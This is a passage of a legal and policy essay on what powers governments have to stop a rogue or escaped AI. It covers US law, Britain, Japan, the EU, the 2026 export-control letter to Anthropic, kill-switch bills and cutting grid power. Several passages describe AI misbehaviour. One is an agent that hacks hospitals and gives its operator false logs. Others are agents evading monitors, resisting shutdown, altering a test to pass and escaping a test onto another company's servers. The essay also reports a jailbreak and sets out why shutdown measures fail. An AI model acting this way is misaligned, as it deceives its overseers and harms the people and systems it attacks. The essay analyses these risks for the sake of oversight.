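*Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (10 U.S.C. § 394) requires the defence secretary to prepare cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies, and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized". It gives attacks by foreign powers as one example, so the president could cite it to justify an operation against an AI that no foreign government controls. It has no explicit geographic limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Congress affirmed in an earlier law that the military may conduct offensive cyber operations at the president's direction, subject to the legal rules that govern conventional weapons.

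Section 394 requires operations to be authorised, but under subsection (e) it does not itself authorise any specific operation. Congress has approved certain operations in advance, but only in "foreign cyberspace". A 2018 law lets Cyber Command respond to sustained attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, and a 2022 law covers sustained attacks by any foreign power on the government or on critical infrastructure. Neither law defines "foreign cyberspace", but the term almost certainly excludes the computers of an American dental clinic.

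The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, a more direct obstacle, makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Related rules bar military personnel from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests, but let them lend equipment and give expert advice to the police. Cyber Command's engineers could therefore help write the hunting program, but FBI agents would have to send it.

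The president's best argument is that deleting the AI is national defence, so the act does not apply. If a foreign army had planted the AI to cut off electricity, soldiers could fight it on American computers just as they could fight invading troops on American soil. The argument is much weaker if the AI belongs to a criminal gang, and weaker still if it escaped from a laboratory by accident.

#### Cyber Command against TrickBot

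Cyber Command has acted against a criminal botnet at least once, according to officials who spoke to *The Washington Post*. The botnet was built with TrickBot, malware that had infected more than a million computers. Its operators, who were probably Russian-speaking, let other criminals use it to steal bank details and install ransomware. In September 2020 it apparently helped deliver ransomware that disrupted about 400 health care sites in the United States and Britain. American officials feared that someone would use it to interfere with that autumn's presidential election.

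On 22 September, and again on 1 October, someone sent infected computers a new settings file with a false address for TrickBot's control server. The address was 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so the infected machines contacted themselves instead of the criminals. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that someone also put millions of false records into TrickBot's database of victims. On 9 October the *Post* attributed the operation to Cyber Command, citing four unnamed officials. Cyber Command declined to comment.

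The law professor Robert Chesney wrote in *Persistently Engaging TrickBot* (2020) that Cyber Command's operation against TrickBot appeared to be its first publicly confirmed action against a non-state group outside an armed conflict. TrickBot had a backup means of communication and was soon working fairly normally again. The officials had not expected to dismantle it permanently, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft and Cyber Command disrupt Russian ransomware network*.

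Chesney still thought the operation worthwhile. Cyber Command could repeat it, and each repetition would use up the criminals' time and money. The operation might also deter them from interfering in the election. These benefits depend on human opponents with limited time and something to fear. Copies of an AI that act independently may have no server address to falsify, and a brief interruption would not reduce their number.

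TrickBot is a poor legal precedent for the president's order. Cyber Command changed a setting in the malware, giving it a false address, but did not remove it. It probably did this on some American computers, because the false address went to infected machines generally, but it did not explain how that was consistent with the Posse Comitatus Act. Microsoft, meanwhile, obtained a court order in Virginia to take the same botnet's control servers offline (Bajak, 2020, *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*).

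#### The Insurrection Act

The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, which President George H. W. Bush used during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. It lets the president send troops if a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also send them without a request if a rebellion or "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence or a conspiracy obstructs that law. Before using the troops, the president must order the insurgents to disperse and go home.

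Congress evidently wrote the Insurrection Act with people in mind. If an armed group had released the AI to help it take over a state government, the president could treat the deletion as part of putting down the revolt. If nobody controls the AI, there are no insurgents to order to disperse. The president's lawyers might still argue that software can be an "unlawful obstruction", and courts might not intervene. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia.

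Even a successful argument would only remove the ban on using soldiers to enforce the law. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, so the soldiers would need a warrant wherever FBI agents would need one.

### Closing networks and freezing foreign property

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close communications facilities or put them under government control. The president can do this for radio after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, but for communication by wire only if there is a war or a threat of war. The powers over wire communication expire six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress chooses.

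A rogue AI that was disabling hospitals could easily count as a national emergency, but it would be hard to call a threat of war without a foreign enemy. The president might therefore have power over mobile phone masts but not over the cables and exchanges that carry most internet traffic. It is also uncertain how the wire provisions, which Congress added in January 1942, apply to the internet.

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes section 706 as rarely, if ever, invoked. But the notes in the U.S. Code list President Roosevelt's order on the control of radio stations, issued three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. They also record that a later president delegated most of these powers to the director of the White House science office, who may use them once the president has made the necessary proclamation.

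Closing a network, like a wider internet shutdown, would leave every copy of the AI in place. The government might argue that a home Wi-Fi router is a radio station and that "control" of it includes changing its settings, but deleting files on the computers connected to it goes much further.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is more useful against some of the AI's hosts. It lets a president block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once she has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. If a foreign gang had released the AI and was paying for its 400 rented servers, the president could order American cloud companies to stop serving the gang.

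The act does not cover a computer that belongs entirely to an American household, and it does not mention destroying anything. It lets the government confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack. Courts may also be reluctant to add powers that Congress left out. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include imposing tariffs. Export controls are a separate power and mainly affect the companies that make or sell AI.

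### How a court would judge the order

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over the steel mills. No statute gave him that power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three.

Courts now usually follow the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, whether the president may act is uncertain and may depend on how urgent events are. The president's power is weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants, because she can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot restrict. Jackson placed the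 steel seizure in this last category because Congress had legislated other procedures for dealing with strikes and had chosen not to include seizure.

A court would probably find that ordering Cyber Command to delete the AI conflicts with the will of Congress, at least if no foreign power was behind the AI. The president's lawyers would claim that Congress authorised the deletion when it told the military to defend the country in cyberspace. Her opponents would have the better case. They would answer that Congress made it a crime to use soldiers as police, limited its advance approvals to foreign cyberspace, and let a rule take effect that allows investigators to enter hijacked computers with a warrant.

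An order to the FBI would be easier to defend, since investigating attacks on computers is already its job. The president could not excuse the FBI from getting a warrant merely by citing national security. In *United States v. U.S. District Court* (1972), the government had tapped telephones without a warrant in a case about the bombing of a CIA office in Michigan. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the government needed a warrant, even though the attorney general had approved the taps to protect the country from domestic attack.

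The president would have a stronger legal case for acting in the first hours of a large attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), which arose from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the Supreme Court held that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress. If the AI were shutting down power stations across several states, few judges would want to order Cyber Command to stop acting against it.

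Courts might not have time to stop an unlawful hunt for a networked AI. Even in *Youngstown*, where the Supreme Court moved very quickly, the ruling came eight weeks after Truman's order. By then a successful hunt would be over, and the ruling would matter mainly to the people who had carried out the hunt. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court held that a navy captain, George Little, had to pay damages for a capture he made under instructions from President Adams's administration. In 1799 he had captured a Danish ship on its way from a French port. Congress had authorised the capture only of ships sailing to French ports, but Little's instructions covered both directions. The Court held that the instructions could not make the capture legal.

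The programmer would be in much the same position as Captain Little. Since *Trump v. United States* (2024), the president has broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, but people who follow her orders do not share it. She could pardon the programmer for federal crimes but not state ones, and she could not protect him from every lawsuit.

### Keeping the operation secret

A president might also want to keep the government's responsibility secret. Covert action is activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government's role is meant to stay hidden. Section 3093 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets the rules for it.

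Before a covert action, the president must sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write one, someone must record the president's decision as it is made, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened, and agencies cannot spend money on a covert action without one.

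The president must normally send the finding to the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, she can send it to only eight senior members. If she gives no advance notice, she must inform Congress "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

These rules also cover hired programmers. The finding must name the agencies that will take a significant part and state whether the president expects to use anyone who doesn't work for the government. The agencies' contractors must follow written rules. Congress had wanted to go further with a 1990 bill that would have treated asking a private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action in itself. President Bush refused to sign it, mainly because he thought that provision was too vague, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee report. The present wording dates from 1991.

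None of this helps the president to delete files in American homes, because the purpose would be to protect American hospitals and section 3093 is about conditions abroad. If a foreign government ran the AI, her lawyers could argue that deleting it would weaken that government. Even then, a finding cannot authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a federal statute. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts only "lawfully authorized" intelligence activity, so the lawyers would need some other source of authority. The finding could not provide it, because the finding would itself be lawful only if the exemption already applied.

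The CIA would be an especially bad choice for the job, because the National Security Act of 1947, which created it, denies it police powers and "internal security functions". Removing a dangerous program from Americans' computers is an internal security function on any ordinary reading. The CIA could study the AI's copies abroad and pass what it learned to the FBI.

The military can avoid the covert-action rules more easily. Under section 394, a secret, or clandestine, military cyber operation counts as a "traditional military activity". Section 3093 excludes such activities, so the president would not need a finding. The defence secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. Watford (2024), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, argues that the division between military activity and intelligence work is outdated because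 the two are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. A president could exploit that uncertainty by choosing whichever label brings weaker oversight. But calling the deletion a military operation would raise the Posse Comitatus Act problem again.

A sealed warrant would give her most of the secrecy she could reasonably need. The PlugX warrants let the FBI hide that operation from computer owners for months, but a judge had to approve each warrant first, and the owners were eventually supposed to be told. If the government covertly deleted an AI from the clinic's computer and broke the booking system, the clinic would never learn whom to blame. The extra secrecy of a covert operation might prevent a dispute with a foreign government over a server in its territory, but it would help very little on a computer in the United States.

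### Who pays for the damage

Under the old doctrine of public necessity, officials could pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, and the owner often had no right to compensation. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to war in *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army took control of three companies' oil depots and blew them up. It paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the depots. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government did not have to pay for the depots.

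The companies had relied on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's secret research data could be property for this purpose. A hospital could therefore bring a claim if the government deliberately wiped its records to destroy an AI, and the government would cite *Caltex* in reply.

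The hospital could reasonably reply that the oil depots were about to fall into enemy hands, so their owners would have lost the use of them anyway, while the hospital was still using its records and there may have been no war. Courts disagree about how far public necessity extends in peacetime. When police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while pursuing a fugitive, a federal appeals court held that the Fifth Amendment did not entitle her to payment because the damage was necessary in an emergency. The Supreme Court declined to hear her case in 2024, but two justices wrote that the question was important and unresolved.

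The dental clinic has a different problem, because nobody meant to damage its booking system. A Fifth Amendment claim generally requires that the government intended the loss, or that the loss was the direct and probable result of its actions. For an accident caused by faulty code, the clinic would have to use the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence.

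That act has a large exception for decisions that involve policy judgement. If officials released the program after two hours of testing because the AI was spreading fast, they would argue that weighing speed against safety was such a decision. The clinic would have a stronger case if the officials had ignored a fixed rule, such as a written requirement to test the program on a particular system.

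The act does not cover the negligence of independent contractors either. If the freelance programmer made the mistake, the government could say he was responsible, and he might reply that he had followed its detailed specifications. That defense can protect a contractor from liability, so the clinic could lose against both.

Even a strong claim can take years. In 2017 FBI agents broke into the wrong house in Atlanta with a battering ram and a stun grenade. The family sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act. In June 2025 the Supreme Court revived their case and sent it back to a lower court, partly to reconsider whether the Act's exception for policy judgements applied.

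Congress could settle the question of compensation in advance. Section 706 already provides it for owners whose communications equipment the government uses or controls. An owner who thinks the government's offer is too low receives 75% of it immediately and can sue for the rest. Under a similar rule for hunting programs, the clinic would be paid while it still needed the money. If the payments came out of the agency's own budget, the agency would also have a reason to test the program properly.

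### Britain: a warrant to look, and another to delete

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows official hacking, which it calls "equipment interference", under a warrant. For an intelligence agency, a senior minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. For the police, a chief constable usually issues the warrant instead of a minister. In an urgent case, the hacking can start before the commissioner approves the warrant, but the commissioner must decide within three working days. These powers are in force, and Parliament amended the act in 2024.

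An equipment-interference warrant is for obtaining communications or other information, so it would let investigators find and study the AI but is not designed for deleting it. To delete files, an intelligence agency would more naturally seek a property warrant under section 5 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. A minister can issue one without a judge's prior approval, although a commissioner can review it later. GCHQ, the agency with the most hacking expertise, can use such a warrant on property in Britain for national security, but not if the only purpose is to fight serious crime. The police have a separate power to interfere with property under the Police Act 1997.

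British safeguards are therefore stronger against reading a private computer than against deleting something from it. That makes sense if the main fear is government spying, but it gives too little protection to an owner whose business depends on the files.

Britain also has an emergency power that the United States lacks. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to communications or health services. The regulations can provide for the destruction of property "with or without compensation", though it is uncertain whether "property" would include data. They lapse after 30 days at most, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. The government did not use the act even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

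British forces also destroyed oil installations ahead of the Japanese advance, in Burma in 1942. Unlike the US Supreme Court in *Caltex*, the House of Lords held in *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1964) that the government had to pay compensation. Parliament retroactively cancelled the right to payment the following year through the War Damage Act.

### Japan: a power designed for neutralisation

In May 2025 Japan's parliament passed laws that let the police and the military (the Self-Defense Forces) enter computers that attackers are using and "neutralise" the threat. These powers took effect on 1 October 2026. Officials can use a security flaw to get in, remove malware, change passwords or switch a machine off, according to Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản sẵn sàng vô hiệu hóa nguồn phát động tấn công*. They normally tell the computer's administrator afterwards. The government's related powers to collect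 and use communications data start on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

In Japan, the police handle most cases. They can act when they find communications connected with a cyberattack, serious harm is likely if they do nothing, and the need is urgent. The military can join them when there is a special need, such as a sophisticated attack with a foreign government behind it. They must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad. Mynavi News' *能動的サイバー防御とは？* (2026) sets out these conditions and notes that private companies still have no right to hack back.

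In Japan, an independent commission headed by Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court, gives the final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. In an emergency, officials can act first and notify the commission later, according to Mynavi News' *【 経済産業省 】企業への不正アクセスが急増 サイバー被害、歯止め利かず* (2026).

The first public request came within weeks, when GMO Internet, a Japanese hosting company, announced on 24 October that it had asked the government to use the new powers against hackers who had stolen its customers' data and were demanding money. It said the attack might have affected up to 26,739 servers. Two days later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said neutralisation was among the options for dealing with such attacks. The government then refused to say whether it had acted for GMO, saying that an answer would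 inform the attackers.

GMO was not one of the infrastructure operators that the laws mainly protect, though the laws could still apply to its case if there was serious harm to the public. It also had no formal right to make the request. The Japanese developer Jxck (2026), in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, stresses that the scheme has no procedure for requesting its use and that the government does not publish its operations.

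Japan's laws are better suited to stopping a rogue AI than the American warrant rule, because they let the police act to prevent harm without having to be gathering evidence of a crime. The police might be able to act even if the AI escaped by accident and nobody committed an offence. The commission will also see every case, so it can build up technical knowledge more easily than a magistrate can. But if it approves operations in secret and the government never confirms them, a business that loses files may find it no easier than the American clinic to discover who deleted them.

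## Ordering a company to stop its AI instead

Remote-access warrants, military operations and Japan's neutralisation powers all let officials change something on a computer that may belong to a bystander. A government can avoid this with a shutdown order, which legally requires a company to restrict or stop an AI system it runs. The company uses its own controls, so the dental clinic keeps its booking system. If the order was a mistake, the company can switch the AI back on.

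In June 2026 the US government issued an order that had much the same effect, although it relied on export control laws.

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, the letter told it to suspend access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) describes the practical effect as a global kill switch.

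The government was worried about what people could do with the models, rather than about the models acting on their own. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way around the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. He said the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

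Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same problem. It also argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Treating Fable differently makes sense only if its safeguards were much weaker than theirs, which Anthropic denied.

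#### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department restricts what American companies may send abroad. It usually changes its rules through a public process, but it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get a licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

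Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce cited two legal provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits badly because the letter applied to people from every foreign country and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible. The other provision fits better because it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

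Even so, Commerce had to show that Anthropic was exporting something. Sending the weights abroad would be an export, and so would releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". But Anthropic's customers only send requests and get answers. The Harvard essay calls it a stretch to treat that as a release, because Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

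Commerce could answer that people can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But according to the essay, giving a foreign national the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

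Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might contain that information, which could justify restricting those answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers.

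Commerce would have had the strongest case for restricting the weights themselves. But that would have affected only foreign employees with access to the weights, possibly including researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. Customers could have kept using both models.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The courts may therefore never have to decide whether the order was lawful.

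#### What the episode showed about speed

The order took the models offline within hours even though its legal basis was doubtful. A wilful breach of export controls can lead to 20 years in prison, so a company has good reason to obey an order before challenging it. Quick compliance is very useful in a real emergency, but if the government is wrong, customers can lose a service for weeks before a court rules.

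Some of those customers were allied governments that used Mythos to find security flaws in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". A week before the letter, the White House had issued a memorandum to stop companies from disabling, without the government's approval, any AI system that American national security staff relied on. Just Security points out that Washington then made Anthropic cut off America's allies in the same way.

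The letter would also have been an odd way to stop a rogue AI, because it restricted who could use the models but did not tell Anthropic to stop running them. If an agent supervised only by Americans had been attacking hospitals from Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could have left it running without breaking the letter's terms as the company described them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks the episode shows the need for a law designed for AI emergencies. He writes that the government had to improvise with a blunt trade tool and had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to build kill switches and would let the Department of Homeland Security order their use.

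The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others over a network, if they and their affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so coverage could change considerably without another vote in Congress.

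Each company would have to be able to do four things:

1. stop the model from producing output;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
4. shut the system down.

A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office says no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

#### When the government could give an order

The homeland security secretary could issue an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and act through the head of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

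An incident is covered if a system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The secretary need not wait for such harm, because an incident also occurs if the system hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, if someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or if there is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples of this scenario include the system changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

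That definition is very broad. A coding assistant that secretly alters a test so its program appears to work might count as pursuing an unintended goal, but that would not warrant a national shutdown. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

Under the bill, Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated responses to a credible risk. A company might first slow the model down, give it less computing power or disable one of its abilities. It could then suspend or shut down the system, or move customers to an earlier version. Officials would have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. A shutdown could also hurt a hospital that relies on the model to schedule operations.

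The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would not get direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, but could inspect its premises and records afterwards to check that it had complied. The company would also have to notify users where practicable, and the secretary would have to report to Congress.

The bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, both of which a hunting program might destroy. Investigators could use the preserved weights to study what went wrong, and the company could use them to restart the model if the secretary had made a mistake. The weights would also be worth stealing, so the company would have to guard them.

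#### Appeals and fines

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it must obey the order in the meantime. If she doesn't respond within five days, the request is denied. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The $20 million fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year from its model. For a company that earned $50 billion, it would be about a seventh of daily revenue, and managers might be tempted to pay it instead of obeying the order. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a judge could then order the company to comply.

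#### Gaps in the bill

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face incident, even though Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the attack involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

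Homeland Security could reasonably answer that the agents were no longer in a test once they had entered another company's servers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The department would find it harder to explain how an unreleased model met the bill's requirements on customers and revenue. The bill may fit the case poorly because it was drafted before OpenAI's disclosure. The draft that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, eight days earlier. Congress could fix this by covering any model a large AI company runs, whether or not the company sells access to it.

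The reporting deadline is also too long. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to Homeland Security. In that time, copies that doubled daily would multiply more than 32,000-fold. The government might hear earlier from a victim, as the public did from Hugging Face, but the victim may not know whose AI it is.

Lieu accepts that the bill would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A company that publishes its weights could still switch off its own service, but people who had downloaded the weights would still have their copies.

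### Other attempts to create a shutdown power

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler rule. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States, but the company would decide when to use it. The requirement would have added little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents. It would be more useful for a company that had never built reliable controls.

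On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill was one of three AI bills before the Senate that month, and that none had a timetable for a vote.

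In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. The order did not need the legislature's approval, so it took effect without the delays that have held up the federal bills. But a governor's order mainly directs state agencies, and creating fines like those in Lieu's bill would require a new state law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can keep or revoke the order.

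#### The European Union's power

The EU already has something close to a shutdown power. Under article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

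Article 93 uses the word "request", but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Fines under Lieu's bill would take 75 days to reach that amount.

The Commission's power is better suited to a dangerous product than to an AI that is already attacking computers. It applies to what companies supply in the European market, so an American developer could withdraw a model from Europe and continue to run it in Texas. It may not cover an unreleased model. The AI Act also sets no procedure for issuing an order within hours, although nothing prevents the Commission from moving quickly if the company cooperates.

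#### Where the American bills stood in December 2026

Neither Lieu's bill nor Kennedy's had become law by early December. On 26 November, Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If Congress does not, the bill will lapse in early January and he will have to introduce it again.

He will then be in a stronger position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November and that their party won majorities in both chambers. But President Trump can veto what they pass. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), members of both parties are interested in kill switches, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

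Trump has preferred to let companies police themselves. The accord that he and the heads of six technology companies signed in September is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). For now, an American president who wanted to stop a company's AI would probably have to ask the company or use export controls again.

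### Cutting off the electricity

If a company refused to stop its AI, or could no longer do so, officials might consider cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, Brown University Climate Solutions Lab, 28 October 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly and lawfully.

Cutting the power is the last of six steps in the paper, because it is the least precise and most costly:

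| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misbehaviour | The developer or the business using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its logins | The developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Stop the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
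| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer, or has been compromised |
| Make network companies disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centres | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut grid power | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

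The paper's main example falls between a minor fault and a threat to civilisation. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful closed model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and electricity companies. It creates new logins for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the agent gives it false logs.

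The original developer cannot stop this agent, because the licence gives it no control over the modified version or the machines running it. Lieu's bill might not help. The medium-sized firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the technology, so Homeland Security could not give it an order. The developer might be large enough to receive an order, but it would have no way to carry it out. Homeland Security could try to prevent this by requiring developers to keep a means of shutting down the models they license.

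Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut the power could fail. One is that officials may not know where the AI is. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so an AI could be in any of many small data centres rather than a few large ones. Another is backup power. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on their own supply. Officials would also have to make the operator turn off its generators, and an operator willing to do that could have switched off the computers instead.

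Legal and institutional uncertainty could also delay the order. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the paper describes a court order as the most realistic route to a shutdown and cutting grid power as a weak last resort. A judge could direct the data centre to switch off only one customer's machines, while cutting the power might stop every other customer's machines and still leave the AI running on a generator.

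These problems could easily occur together. An AI that deceives its operator also makes it harder for officials to agree there is an emergency, and one that steals the operator's logins may be able to block the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile AI would try to cause this combination of failures. They also accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the AI can move to other computers faster than people can find it and issue an order.

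### Choosing the right switch

Officials usually have better options than cutting the power. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes switches at every level, from the chips and buildings up to the software that lets a model take actions. Most levels have both narrow and broad switches. For example, a network company can block one address or disconnect many, and a data centre can turn off one chip or the whole building.

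Different people control these switches, and the person who can stop a system may not be its developer or owner. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the model's provider can close the criminal's account or block the harness. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several companies to act at once. Before giving an order, officials need to know where the activity comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch, and how to confirm that it worked.

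A weakness of Lieu's bill is that Homeland Security could give orders only to the large AI companies the bill covers. It could not use the same power to order an internet carrier to block an address or a small cloud company to turn off a server, unless that company also met the bill's tests. An official investigating an escaped agent might work out within an hour which address to block or server to turn off, and then need a court order or the company's voluntary cooperation to get it done.

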